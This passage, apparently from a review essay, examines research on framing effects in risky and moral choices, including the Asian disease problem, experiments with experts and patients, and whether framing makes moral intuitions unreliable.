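In both experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the text no longer mentioned "none" and grew when it mentioned only "none". Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments about sick children, with about 900 participants each. One varied the gamble's probability of success between 25% and 72%. The other made the gamble's average outcome 20% better or worse than the sure option, which had no significant effect on how often people chose the gamble. This result is hard to explain if people multiply values by weights, but expected if they compare categories.

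These results don't support fuzzy-trace theory alone, because the explicated valence account also predicts no effect when both options mention only good outcomes in the gain frame and only bad ones in the loss frame. The shortened texts also leave out what happens in some cases. Someone who reads only that there is a 1/3 probability that nobody will die could reasonably hope that most people survive in the other 2/3 of cases too. The very large effect in the last row of the table may therefore come partly from gambles that no longer seem equivalent. Prospect theory also has a partial defense, because its prediction assumes that readers fill in the missing outcome correctly, and the theory itself doesn't specify that they do.

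### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

Leaving part of the sure option unstated may also change how people read its number. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that researchers have wrongly assumed that everyone reads "200 people will be saved" as exactly 200. In ordinary language, a number can also mean "at least" that many, as when someone with more than $20 says they have $20 for lunch.

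On this lower-bound reading, the sure options in the two frames are different programs. In the gain frame, at least 200 people will be saved, while in the loss frame at least 400 will die, so at most 200 will survive. The gamble accounts for all 600 people, so it is harder to read this way, and its average stays at 200 survivors. A person who wanted to save as many lives as possible would then choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

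In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel asked participants to choose between two plans for 600 people in a war-torn region, in wording close to the disease problem, and then asked how they had read the numbers. Of those who saw the usual incomplete sure option, 64% said that its number meant "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". Only participants with the "at least" reading showed a framing effect. 76% had chosen the plan that would save more lives according to their own reading of both options.

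When Mandel described the options completely, only 24% of participants read the numbers as "at least" and 59% read them as "exactly", and the framing effect disappeared. This offers another explanation for Kühberger's 1995 result, since naming both groups of people makes clear that the numbers are exact.

Explaining the numbers has a similar effect. When Mandel told people that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% took "200 will be saved" to mean at most 200, and 64% took "400 will die" to mean at least 400. Both readings allow no more than 200 survivors. Jou and colleagues found in 1996 that the framing effect disappears when people read such an explanation. But the limited supply of vaccine also makes it obvious what will happen to the other 400 people, so this result fits theories about incomplete descriptions equally well.

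*Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) points out a weakness in asking people after they choose how they read the numbers. Someone who has just chosen to save 200 people might say "at least 200" to justify that choice. In a 2022 experiment, Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about how people had read the numbers. In that experiment, 79% said they had read them as exact, and the framing effect appeared both among them and among the others. The difference from Mandel's 30% is large enough to cast doubt on either figure as a measure of how people understood the numbers when they chose.

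Mandel ran a more direct test in another 2014 experiment by adding "exactly" to the options, with about 38 people in each group. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved and was no longer statistically significant.

Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated this experiment online with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly" (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the same word in a classroom demonstration for years. Among 250 students over two years of classes, 63% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. Simmons and Nelson also noted that the reduction in Mandel's experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.293). Because his groups were so small, the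 95% confidence interval for his 16-point gap runs from about −6 to 38 points, which is compatible with either no framing effect or one of the usual size.

Mandel welcomed the replication, writing that replications matter whatever their results, and published a longer reply on his own website that disputed parts of it. He kept the lower-bound reading. In his 2015 article, he relied mainly on what people had said the numbers meant and did not discuss the experiments with "exactly".

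In 2016 Chick, Reyna and Corbin did not just add a word but trained people to read the numbers as exact and to fill in whatever an option left unsaid. They tested people on this before and after the choice, and even those who passed showed a framing effect. The result supports fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna helped found, but it also agrees with other researchers' findings. Claus and Walch put the German word for "exactly" into both options and had 52 students answer both frames, with other tasks in between. More students still chose the sure option in the gain frame (51.9%) than in the loss frame (34.6%).

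Claus and Walch also compared the German expressions for "at most" and "up to". Both set an upper limit, so 200 saved becomes 200 survivors or fewer, while 400 deaths becomes 200 survivors or more. If people care only about the range of possible outcomes, both expressions should reverse the framing effect. "At most" reversed it, but "up to" produced the usual effect. The difference seems to lie in tone, since "up to 200 people will be saved" sounds like good news, while "at most 200 people will be saved" draws attention to the people who won't be.

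The lower-bound reading therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, since many people give this reading when asked, and Mandel's experiment with "exactly" was too small to rule out a reduction in the framing effect. Chick, Reyna and Corbin accepted that ambiguous wording might explain some of the framing effects in earlier studies.

### Matching the descriptions

Most of these experiments changed one or two descriptions at a time. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou tested all the combinations. A description can give only the option's good part, only its bad part or both. Three versions of the sure option and three of the risky option make nine combinations in each frame, and 81 ways to compare a gain frame with a loss frame.

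Only nine of the 81 comparisons are matched, meaning the options mention the same parts of the outcome in both frames. The standard disease problem is unmatched because its sure option mentions survivors in the gain frame and deaths in the loss frame. The matched version of "200 people are saved" is "200 people do not die".

DeKay and Dou tested 906 people online and 521 students. DeKay's 2026 paper reports a replication with 1,697 US adults. Each participant read one of the 18 combinations in four scenarios, only one of which concerned human lives. The table shows how often participants in the replication chose the risky option, with the matched comparisons in rows.

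| Sure option mentions | Risky option mentions | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good part | Good part | 36.7% | 52.2% | 15.5 |
| Both parts | Good part | 43.9% | 64.2% | 20.3 |
| Bad part | Good part | 62.0% | 82.3% | 20.3 |
| Good part | Both parts | 23.8% | 25.5% | 1.7 |
| Both parts | Both parts | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| Bad part | Both parts | 35.2% | 47.5% | 12.3 |
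| Good part | Bad part | 11.3% | 20.7% | 9.4 |
| Both parts | Bad part | 17.9% | 28.3% | 10.4 |
| Bad part | Bad part | 20.9% | 29.6% | 8.7 |

The standard framing effect comes from comparing two different rows, 23.8% in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame. Choosing other pairs of rows can change the effect's size and even reverse its direction. Comparing 11.3% in the gain frame with 82.3% in the loss frame gives a gap of 71 points. Comparing 62.0% with 20.7% gives a gap of 41 points in the opposite direction, even though the outcomes in the loss frame are still described in terms of deaths.

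We can also use the table to divide the standard effect roughly between the frame and the description of the sure option, meaning whether it mentions the 200 people or the 400. Within the gain frame, changing the sure option from "200 people are saved" to "400 people are not saved" raises the share choosing the gamble from 23.8% to 35.2%. Then switching to the loss frame, where "400 people die", raises it to 47.5%. In this order, the two changes each contribute about half of the 23.7 points. If we change the frame first, so that the sure option becomes "200 people do not die", the frame contributes less than 2 points and the description 22. Only about 60 people read each of these four combinations, so the exact division is uncertain, but the description matters in either order.

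DeKay and Dou summarize this pattern with a simple version of the explicated valence account. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good part, −1 if it mentions only the bad part, and 0 if it mentions both. Subtracting the sure option's score from the risky option's gives −1 for the standard gain frame and +1 for the standard loss frame. In the replication, each additional point in this difference multiplied the odds of choosing the risky option by about 2.4. Fuzzy-trace theory also predicted the choices fairly well.

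But neither theory fully explained them. Among people whose descriptions had the same score, the odds of choosing the gamble were still about twice as high in the loss frame. All nine matched comparisons showed a gap in the usual direction, and seven were statistically significant.

The comparison in which both options are complete is the most telling, because people have no missing numbers to fill in and little reason to read the stated ones as "at least". Earlier researchers had concluded that the framing effect disappears under these conditions, and the first sign that it persists came from only 97 people in DeKay and Dou's experiment. The replication had 477 people in this comparison and found a gap of 9.9 points, about two fifths of the standard effect. The gap was significant in three of the four scenarios. It also appeared whichever option came first. Order had been a concern because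 DeKay and Dou had always listed the sure option first.

DeKay suggests that earlier studies may have missed this effect because they were small, typically with fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions. This is plausible, since an experiment with 50 people in each frame and one choice per person would detect a gap of 10 percentage points only about one time in five. Differences in participants and procedures may also have contributed. Most of the earlier studies took place outside the United States, and one used videos of balls rolling down tracks instead of written options.

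### Which theories survive

Prospect theory does not explain why the effect grows, shrinks or reverses depending on how the options are described, so it cannot fully explain the disease problem. It may still explain part of the effect that remains when the descriptions are complete. Those descriptions refer to people being saved or not saved in one frame and dying or not dying in the other, and this difference could move the reference point a little. DeKay's experiment does not rule that out.

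Fuzzy-trace theory explains much more of the pattern, but it does not explain why framing still has an effect when the options are described completely. With complete descriptions of both options, some comparisons between categories favor the sure option and others favor the gamble, so they cancel out in both frames. DeKay tried three versions of the theory, which differed in how people compare "some not saved" with "none saved", and a framing effect remained in all three.

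The lower-bound reading leaves the same part of the effect unexplained. It also fits the data only if the wording of the risky option matters nearly twice as much as the wording of the sure option. But Mandel found that people are less likely to read "at least" into incomplete risky options than into incomplete sure ones, which suggests that the risky option's wording should matter less.

Of the theories DeKay tested, only a modified explicated valence account removed the remainder. It builds on Kühberger and Tanner's intuition that "some people will not be saved" is milder than "no one will be saved". In DeKay's version, "400 people will not be saved" therefore scores −0.23 instead of −1, and "200 people will not die" scores 0.23 instead of +1. A complete sure option scores the average of its two parts, about 0.39 in the gain frame and −0.39 in the loss frame, so it still sounds somewhat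 better when it is described in terms of saving people. The predicted effect for complete descriptions is 39% of the standard one, close to what DeKay found.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeKay estimated how mild the negations were from the same data and had not planned this version of the model in advance. The model also predicts an equally large effect in every matched comparison, but the observed gaps range from about 2 to 20 points. The small groups would cause some of that variation. In the model's favor, the estimate from the replication also removed the remaining effect in DeKay and Dou's two earlier samples.

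If the modified account is right, it matters how strongly positive or negative a word sounds, not just which of the two it is. *Framing Pragmatics* supports this idea, finding that the positive or negative tone of the words explains answers to the disease problem better than reference points do. Query theory is also consistent with this idea, since a more positive or negative word could influence which reasons come to mind first, but DeKay did not measure people's reasons.

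Researchers could test whether mild negations cause the framing effect by adding them to the gamble. In DeKay's experiment, only the sure option contained them, while the gamble referred to no people being saved or no people dying. If the gamble were instead described as "a 2/3 probability that 600 people will not be saved" in the gain frame, and a 1/3 probability that 600 people will not die in the loss frame, both options would contain the same mild wording. On the modified account, the framing effect with complete descriptions should then disappear. DeKay cautions that negations may work differently in a risky option, in which case the prediction would fail.

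## Philosophers, officials, doctors and patients

Experiments with philosophers, accountants, intelligence agents, politicians and doctors mostly find framing effects as large as those in other people. If the effects came from haste or inexperience, they should be weaker in these groups, whose members reason for a living or make risky decisions at work. But nearly all of the choices in these experiments were hypothetical. There is much less evidence about real decisions, and it comes mainly from medicine.

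### Philosophers

For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) emailed academics in philosophy and other departments at American universities. Of those who responded, 497 had a graduate degree in philosophy and 921 had one in another field. Most in both groups had a doctorate. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialized in ethics.

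Each participant faced two choices, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and one about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. One choice was framed as gains and the other as losses, in random order. As in the original disease problem, the sure option left 200 survivors, and the gamble left 200 on average.

On the first case, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky option in the loss frame and 32% in the gain frame, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. The philosophers' gap of 47 points is close to the original 50 and well above the usual 20 to 30. It is not significantly larger than the other academics' gap of 40, but the results do rule out the possibility that philosophical training protects much against framing. The confidence interval implies that the frame's effect on the odds of choosing the risky option was at most about a quarter weaker among philosophers,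 and it may have been twice as strong.

Half the participants received instructions to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before each answer and were told to think of arguments on both sides and of "different ways of describing the case". The median time on the first case rose from 45 to 77 seconds, but the framing effect did not shrink. An extra half minute is little reflection compared with writing a paper or arguing with a colleague. But the instructions came close to giving away the solution, since anyone who redescribed 200 people saved as 400 deaths would have seen the other frame.

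The answers to the second case were closer to an even split. We can estimate them from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's regression results by averaging the figures for the philosophers and the other academics.

| Order of the frames | Risky option, first case | Risky option, second case | Average of both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, then gain | 81% | about 57% | about 69% |
| Gain, then loss | 37% | about 60% | about 49% |

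Whichever frame came first, the share choosing the gamble moved by more than 20 percentage points in the direction of the second frame. At least that share of people must therefore have chosen the sure option in one case and the gamble in the other. But among second answers alone, the gap between the frames is only about 3 points, because people's tendency to stick with their first answer almost cancels the effect of the new wording.

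A person with a settled view about trading certainty against chance would answer both cases the same way, whichever came first. These participants seem instead to have formed a view under the first frame and then partly kept it. This is a problem for attempts to neutralize framing by asking everyone both versions, because by the estimates above, the average over both cases still differs by about 20 points depending on which frame people saw first.

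Schwitzgebel and Cushman also use the second answers to argue against the lower-bound reading, on which "200 will be saved" means at least 200. Each scenario was worded the same whether it came first or second, so a difference in literal meaning should have produced the same gap in both sets of answers. They add that experts presumably knew the numbers were meant exactly. The first argument is weakened by the possibility that people wanted to stay consistent with their first answer, which could hide such a difference. The second is harder to rebut, since 62% of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects and loss aversion.

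That familiarity made no detectable difference, and neither did claiming expertise on the subject (13% of the philosophers) or reporting a stable opinion from before the experiment (26%). But these subgroups were small. Only about 65 philosophers claimed expertise, so a moderate benefit of expertise could have gone undetected.

The same participants each judged two sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In each dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In the Drop case, someone can use a lever to open a trapdoor that drops a person into its path. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

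Order mattered most for Switch, whose rating averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2, and for Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. As a result, order affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Among participants who saw Switch first, 24% rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

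Here too, philosophers did no better than other academics. The delay for reflection made people less likely to rate the two cases alike (39%, against 54% without it) but did not reduce the effect of order. Among the ethics professors, 26% rated the cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between these increases does not suggest that specialists are better, but it is only weak evidence that they are worse, because it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06) and was one of many that Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested.

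Philosophers' views on general principles varied less than their verdicts on cases, but they still varied. They endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect, at about the same rate in both orders (59% and 62%). In an earlier study by the same two researchers, the rates were 62% and 46%. The choice of cases did affect answers about another principle. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them less directly, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

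Schwitzgebel and Cushman say these results surprised them. They are still inclined to think that some level of expertise protects people from these effects, and wouldn't expect a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote classic papers on these dilemmas, to change her verdict with the order of the cases. But they have not found that level. They suggest that changing how institutions present choices, or training people with feedback, may work better than more reflection.

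### Accountants and intelligence agents

Philosophers may be good at argument without being especially good with numbers, so Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, tested 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. The accountants had practiced for 11 years on average, and American accountants learn the mathematics of expected value and expected utility in their training. Each participant answered one problem about a deadly disease and one about business, in opposite frames.

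The instructions stated that every number was exact, so "$10 for sure" could not mean $9 or $11. Both groups still showed a framing effect, which is further evidence against the lower-bound reading. The effect among accountants was no smaller when the problem was about business, the field they knew best.

Reyna and colleagues also gave everyone the cognitive reflection test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. About a third of the accountants and a third of the students solved all three, twice the usual share. High scorers still showed robust framing effects, and among students the effect grew with the score.

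Skill with numbers may not help much with the disease problem, because the two options have the same average outcome. The same experiment included choices about money in which one option had a higher average payoff, such as $1 million for certain against a gamble worth $1.39 million on average. People with higher reflection scores chose such gambles more often. Calculation could protect someone from framing only if they also thought of the other frame, and participants who saw the two frames in unrelated stories had little reason to do so.

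An earlier experiment suggested that experience might increase framing effects. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 problems in both frames to intelligence staff, college students and other adults. The intelligence staff showed larger framing effects than the students and were also more confident in their choices. The groups included 36 intelligence staff (about three quarters of them special agents), 63 students and 54 other college-educated adults (Jarrett, 2013, *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*).

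The result fits fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people rely more on the gist of a problem as they gain experience. By changing the task in a way derived from that theory, Reyna and her colleagues could also make the students look as biased as the agents. But a study of 36 people from one profession can't establish that experience is the cause. Agents also differ from students in age, temperament and how they were selected, and a comparison at a single point in time can't separate the effects of these differences from that of experience. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found no significant difference in framing effects between types of participant. The safer conclusion is that professional experience with risk does not remove the effect.

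### Politicians and managers

Elected politicians decide on public risks and have to defend their decisions to voters. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the disease problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to samples of citizens from those countries. Their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* contain the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. The table shows the estimated share choosing the risky option.

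| Group | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| All citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 |
| Belgian politicians | 41% | 83% | 42 |
| Canadian politicians | 34% | 79% | 45 |
| Israeli politicians | 53% | 69% | 16 |

The small gap in Israel comes from only 29 people, and its margin of error includes both no effect and an effect as large as Canada's. Across the three countries, the frame changed the politicians' odds of gambling by a factor of about 5.6 and the citizens' by about 4.3. With so few politicians, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it is fairly clear that holding office did not make the politicians much less sensitive to the wording.

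The experiment also varied how accountable the politicians would feel. Another task in the same project was about extending a loan program that had lost money. In its high-accountability version, an election was a month away and reporters were asking how the politician would vote. For the disease problem, politicians chose the gamble 60% of the time under low accountability and 54% under high accountability, which is not a statistically significant difference. Belgians took fewer risks under high accountability and Canadians took more, but neither change was significant.

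We can see from these figures whether accountability makes politicians more cautious, but not whether it makes them more consistent. That would require comparing the gap between the frames under high and low accountability, and the published tables combine the two frames. Sheffer and Loewen (2019) used the same four versions of the disease problem to study politicians' confidence of re-election, but they too were interested only in the overall rate of risk-taking. In a separate experiment with 440 local politicians in the United States, they again found that the frame changed the politicians' choices. Reminding the politicians of their accountability to voters made some of them take more risks, so pressure from voters does not reliably produce caution.

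Deciding for someone else could be another kind of responsibility that encourages care. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, tested this in four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway. They were financial advisers at a trade union, leaders in a local government organization, leaders at a hospital, and a general sample of employees and managers. The problems concerned pensions, layoffs and pay, and participants decided either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Layoffs were a current concern because the research took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

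Deciding for someone else had no consistent effect on risk-taking and did not change the framing effect. In all four experiments, participants favored the risky option slightly more in the loss frame, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 9 (d of about 0.15 to 0.18).

The small framing effect among Mayiwar's specialists should not be credited to their professional experience. Mayiwar had everyone answer both frames of the same problem in succession, which can shrink the gap, as it did among Lambdin and Shaffer's students. The fourth experiment gave a general sample a problem unrelated to their jobs and found an effect about as large as the one among specialists. The topics were also less grave than mass death.

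Mayiwar mentions another reason why responsibility might not help. Dorison and Heller (2022) found that people trust decision-makers more, and think them better leaders, when their choices respond to the frame. If so, officials who ignored the wording might lose trust even though their choices were more consistent.

### Doctors and patients

Doctors were among the first experts to be given the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that they had seen the usual pattern among physicians and university faculty, but gave no figures. An extract from their later work, *Psychology of Preferences*, adds that most of the large number of physicians they asked preferred the sure option in the gain frame. However, stopping an epidemic is a problem for public-health officials that most doctors never face, and a choice between treatments is closer to doctors' work.

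Barbara McNeil and colleagues studied such a choice in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), the original source of the lung cancer problem. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation.

All three groups found surgery more attractive when they read survival figures instead of mortality figures. *Puzzle*, a short retelling on the website Statistics.com, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery in the survival version and 50% in the mortality version. This 34-point gap is larger than the 26 points that Tversky and Kahneman report for the study as a whole. A 10% chance of death in the first month evidently deterred physicians more than a 90% chance of surviving it, although they deal with such figures at work.

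McNeil and colleagues also varied whether participants knew which treatments they were choosing between. Participants chose surgery more often when it was named than when the two treatments had neutral labels. They therefore brought their own beliefs about surgery to the choice, and the frame still affected them. The physicians were imagining themselves as patients, so the study does not show how they would have advised a real patient whose scans and history they knew.

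*Describing Treatment Effects to Patients* (Moxey et al., 2003) reviewed 40 experiments on framing in health decisions. People were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery over other treatments when they read survival rates instead of mortality rates. Framing had less obvious effects on choices about vaccination and healthy behavior. Framing effects were also less convincing in studies that had better methods or looked at actual decisions, though they did not disappear.

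A Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues (2011), *Framing of Health Information Messages*, covered 35 studies with 16,342 participants. Eleven comparisons tested whether a message was more persuasive when it described the same attribute positively or negatively. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.37. Only one comparison of this type measured behavior, and it found little or no difference. The review does not contradict McNeil's result, because its messages cover much more than choices between dangerous treatments. But it gives reason to doubt that every change from survival to mortality figures will alter what patients do.

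### Choices that went into medical records

Researchers have rarely been able to vary how a choice with real consequences is presented, but they have done so with advance directives, legal documents in which people state what care they want if they become too ill to decide. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), Scott Halpern and colleagues randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three forms. One had a box already ticked for care aimed at comfort, another had a box ticked for care aimed at extending life, and the third had no boxes ticked. Patients could change any box.

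When the form came with the comfort box already ticked, 77% of patients chose comfort, compared with 61% when no box was ticked and 43% when the life-extending box was ticked. If a ticked box never put anyone off that option, 43% of patients would have chosen comfort on any form, 23% would never have chosen it, and the remaining third would have chosen whichever option was ticked. Halpern and colleagues conclude that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about such care.

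This is a default effect rather than a risky-choice framing effect, because the descriptions of the options stayed the same and neither option was a gamble set against a certainty. Patients might have taken the ticked box as a recommendation from the hospital, in which case following it could be sensible. Or they might have left it ticked to save effort, which seems a poor reason for a decision about one's own death but may be a common one. Either way, these patients were far closer to the decision than any philosopher imagining a nuclear accident, and an arbitrary feature of the form still changed many of their answers.

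Halpern and colleagues repeated the experiment in a larger trial published in 2020. Of 492 patients in the analysis, 264 returned a legally valid directive, and the researchers then told them about the defaults. The share choosing comfort was 63.5% on the form that favored it, 49.5% on the neutral form and 37.5% on the form that favored extending life. The gap between the two defaults was 26 points, compared with 34 in the first experiment.

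The trial followed the patients for a median of 18 months. The number of days they spent alive and out of hospital did not clearly differ between the three forms, nor did the other outcomes the researchers measured. The default therefore changed real directives but had no detectable effect on the care that followed. Many patients would not yet have reached the point where the directive applied, and doctors and relatives also influence treatment. Nearly half the patients never returned a form, which would have further weakened any effect.

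Patients' wishes may also change between signing a directive and needing it. Auriemma and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that asked people about their wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness, which is encouraging because the directives of seriously ill patients are the most likely to take effect.

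A figure of 70% is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because people who answer at random will often repeat themselves. If each person had an independent 80% chance of refusing a treatment each time they were asked, about 68% would give the same answer twice. A stable answer can also depend on how the question was asked, since someone who accepts a pre-ticked box today may accept the same box next year.

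A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since a patient who has spent a month on a ventilator knows something they did not know when they signed the form. But the nine studies that looked at changes in health found no consistent link with changes in preferences, so new medical circumstances do not obviously explain the instability. Preferences for refusing treatment were more stable than preferences for receiving it. People who had already taken part in planning their care also had more stable preferences, perhaps because planning helped them decide, or because people with firm views are more willing to plan.

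## Framing and repetition in moral dilemmas

In the disease problem, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a sacrificial dilemma, they judge whether someone should save five people when the only way to do so is to cause the death of one. Both outcomes are certain, so attitudes to risk can't explain why a new wording would change the answer. Wording and order still influence these judgments in many experiments, though less reliably than wording influences choices in the disease problem. Many people also change their answers from one week to the next when the text stays the same.

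### Saving five or killing one

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people hypothetical dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another would die. Half the participants read a version that described the choice as killing, and half read a version with identical outcomes that described it as saving. The wording strongly influenced their answers. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives the example of the Switch case, where more people agreed with pulling the lever to divert a runaway trolley when it was described as saving the five people in the trolley's path than when it was described as killing the one person on the side track.

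One of these descriptions mentions the five people and the other mentions the one person, so they differ in more than tone. The disease problem's descriptions were mismatched in a similar way, and part of the effect there came from which people the sure option mentioned.

The effect of wording may not be robust. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports an experiment in which 1,040 people each answered the trolley dilemma in one of two frames. Choices did not differ significantly between the frames, and an equivalence test indicated that any difference was very small.

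Changing the moral term in the question also makes little difference. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked 740 people whether various acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". On a scale from 1 to 9, the average rating ranged only from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". The order of the cases mattered more. People judged the acts in three trolley cases less harshly when the side-track case came first (3.7) than when it came last (4.9). Petrinovich and O'Neill had found an order effect in only one of their three series of dilemmas.

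*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), the largest summary of this research, is a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive wording, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. The average effect in the between-subjects experiments was d = 0.50, or a gap of about 24 percentage points by Kühberger's formula.

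The studies showed clear signs of publication bias. Small studies with weak effects were rare, and many results lay right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until the small studies are spread evenly around the average. Adding 93 studies reduced d to 0.22, or about 11 points.

The corrected figure may be too low, at least for the disease problem. Trim-and-fill can overcorrect when true effects differ between studies, as they did here. The Many Labs project, which did not select which results to publish, also found a d of 0.60 for that problem.

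A bigger difficulty is that the average hardly covers moral dilemmas. Of 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it, leaving only 36 from all other scenarios. McDonald and colleagues give no separate average for these 36, but we can estimate it. All scenarios other than the original disease problem averaged 0.46, and the modified versions averaged 0.53, so the other 36 must have averaged roughly 0.3 before any correction for publication bias.

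The disease problem's inclusion in the analysis is also debatable. McDonald and colleagues excluded studies that asked for a choice or preference instead of a moral judgment, yet the disease problem asks people which program they would favor. Demaree-Cotton left it out of her review for this reason, along with the experiments by Petrinovich and O'Neill.

### The argument that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable

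Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who also worked on the meta-analysis, argued in 2008 that framing effects undermine moral intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified even if the believer can't infer them from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference.
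2. Where framing influences moral intuitions, it makes them unreliable.
3. Framing influences our moral intuitions in many kinds of circumstances.
4. We should be aware of this influence.
5. Therefore, in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference.

The second step is to infer error from inconsistency, since there is no agreed list of right answers to check moral beliefs against. If two descriptions of the trolley case are morally equivalent, pulling the lever can't be right under one and wrong under the other. Someone who would give different verdicts must be mistaken in one of them, even if we don't know which. An intuitionist can reply that the descriptions convey different information and so are not equivalent, but would have to show this case by case.

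The fourth step is needed because the first applies only to people who ought to know about the problem. The conclusion is narrower than general skepticism about morality. Sinnott-Armstrong allows that people can have justified moral beliefs, but says that in these circumstances they need an argument to support them.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of discussion and objects to the second and third. A process that makes occasional errors can still be reliable enough, as eyesight is. She therefore rewrites the second step to say that intuitions are unreliable if frames are *sufficiently likely* to determine them, and the third to say that frames are that likely to determine them in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong had not estimated this probability, so Demaree-Cotton tried to estimate it from published experiments.

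### How many judgments change

Demaree-Cotton estimates how often order affects moral judgments by comparing groups that saw the same cases in different orders. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. People rated how immoral this was if the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. From this difference, Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that the order determined a person's judgment and a 78% chance that the judgment would have stayed the same.

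Across the studies in her review, moral judgments had, on average, about an 80% chance of staying the same when the framing changed. Most of the studies varied the order of cases, and a few varied whether the person in the dilemma was "you" or someone else. She is inclined to think that 80% is good enough for a belief to be justified until someone gives a reason against it. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable error rate was 45%.

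This estimate is the most favorable the data allow because, as with the disease problem, the difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people who would switch. In the car example, between 22% and 46% of people could have judged differently in the other order. McDonald and colleagues make the same criticism of her method.

Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that consistency is not the same as reliability, since a person can be consistently wrong. But we can use inconsistency to calculate a minimum error rate. If a frame changes the verdicts of 20% of people, each of them is right under one wording and wrong under the other. If both wordings are equally common, at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong. The other 80% of people might be right or wrong under both wordings.

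By this reasoning, a frame would have to change 90% of verdicts to guarantee an error rate of 45%. The largest difference in Demaree-Cotton's table is 40 percentage points, which guarantees an error rate of only 20%. Framing effects alone therefore can't establish the error rate in Sinnott-Armstrong's example. But he did not commit to a precise cutoff, and framing is only one possible source of error. McDonald and colleagues argue that we should tolerate less unreliability when mistakes have serious consequences, as they do when lives are at stake.

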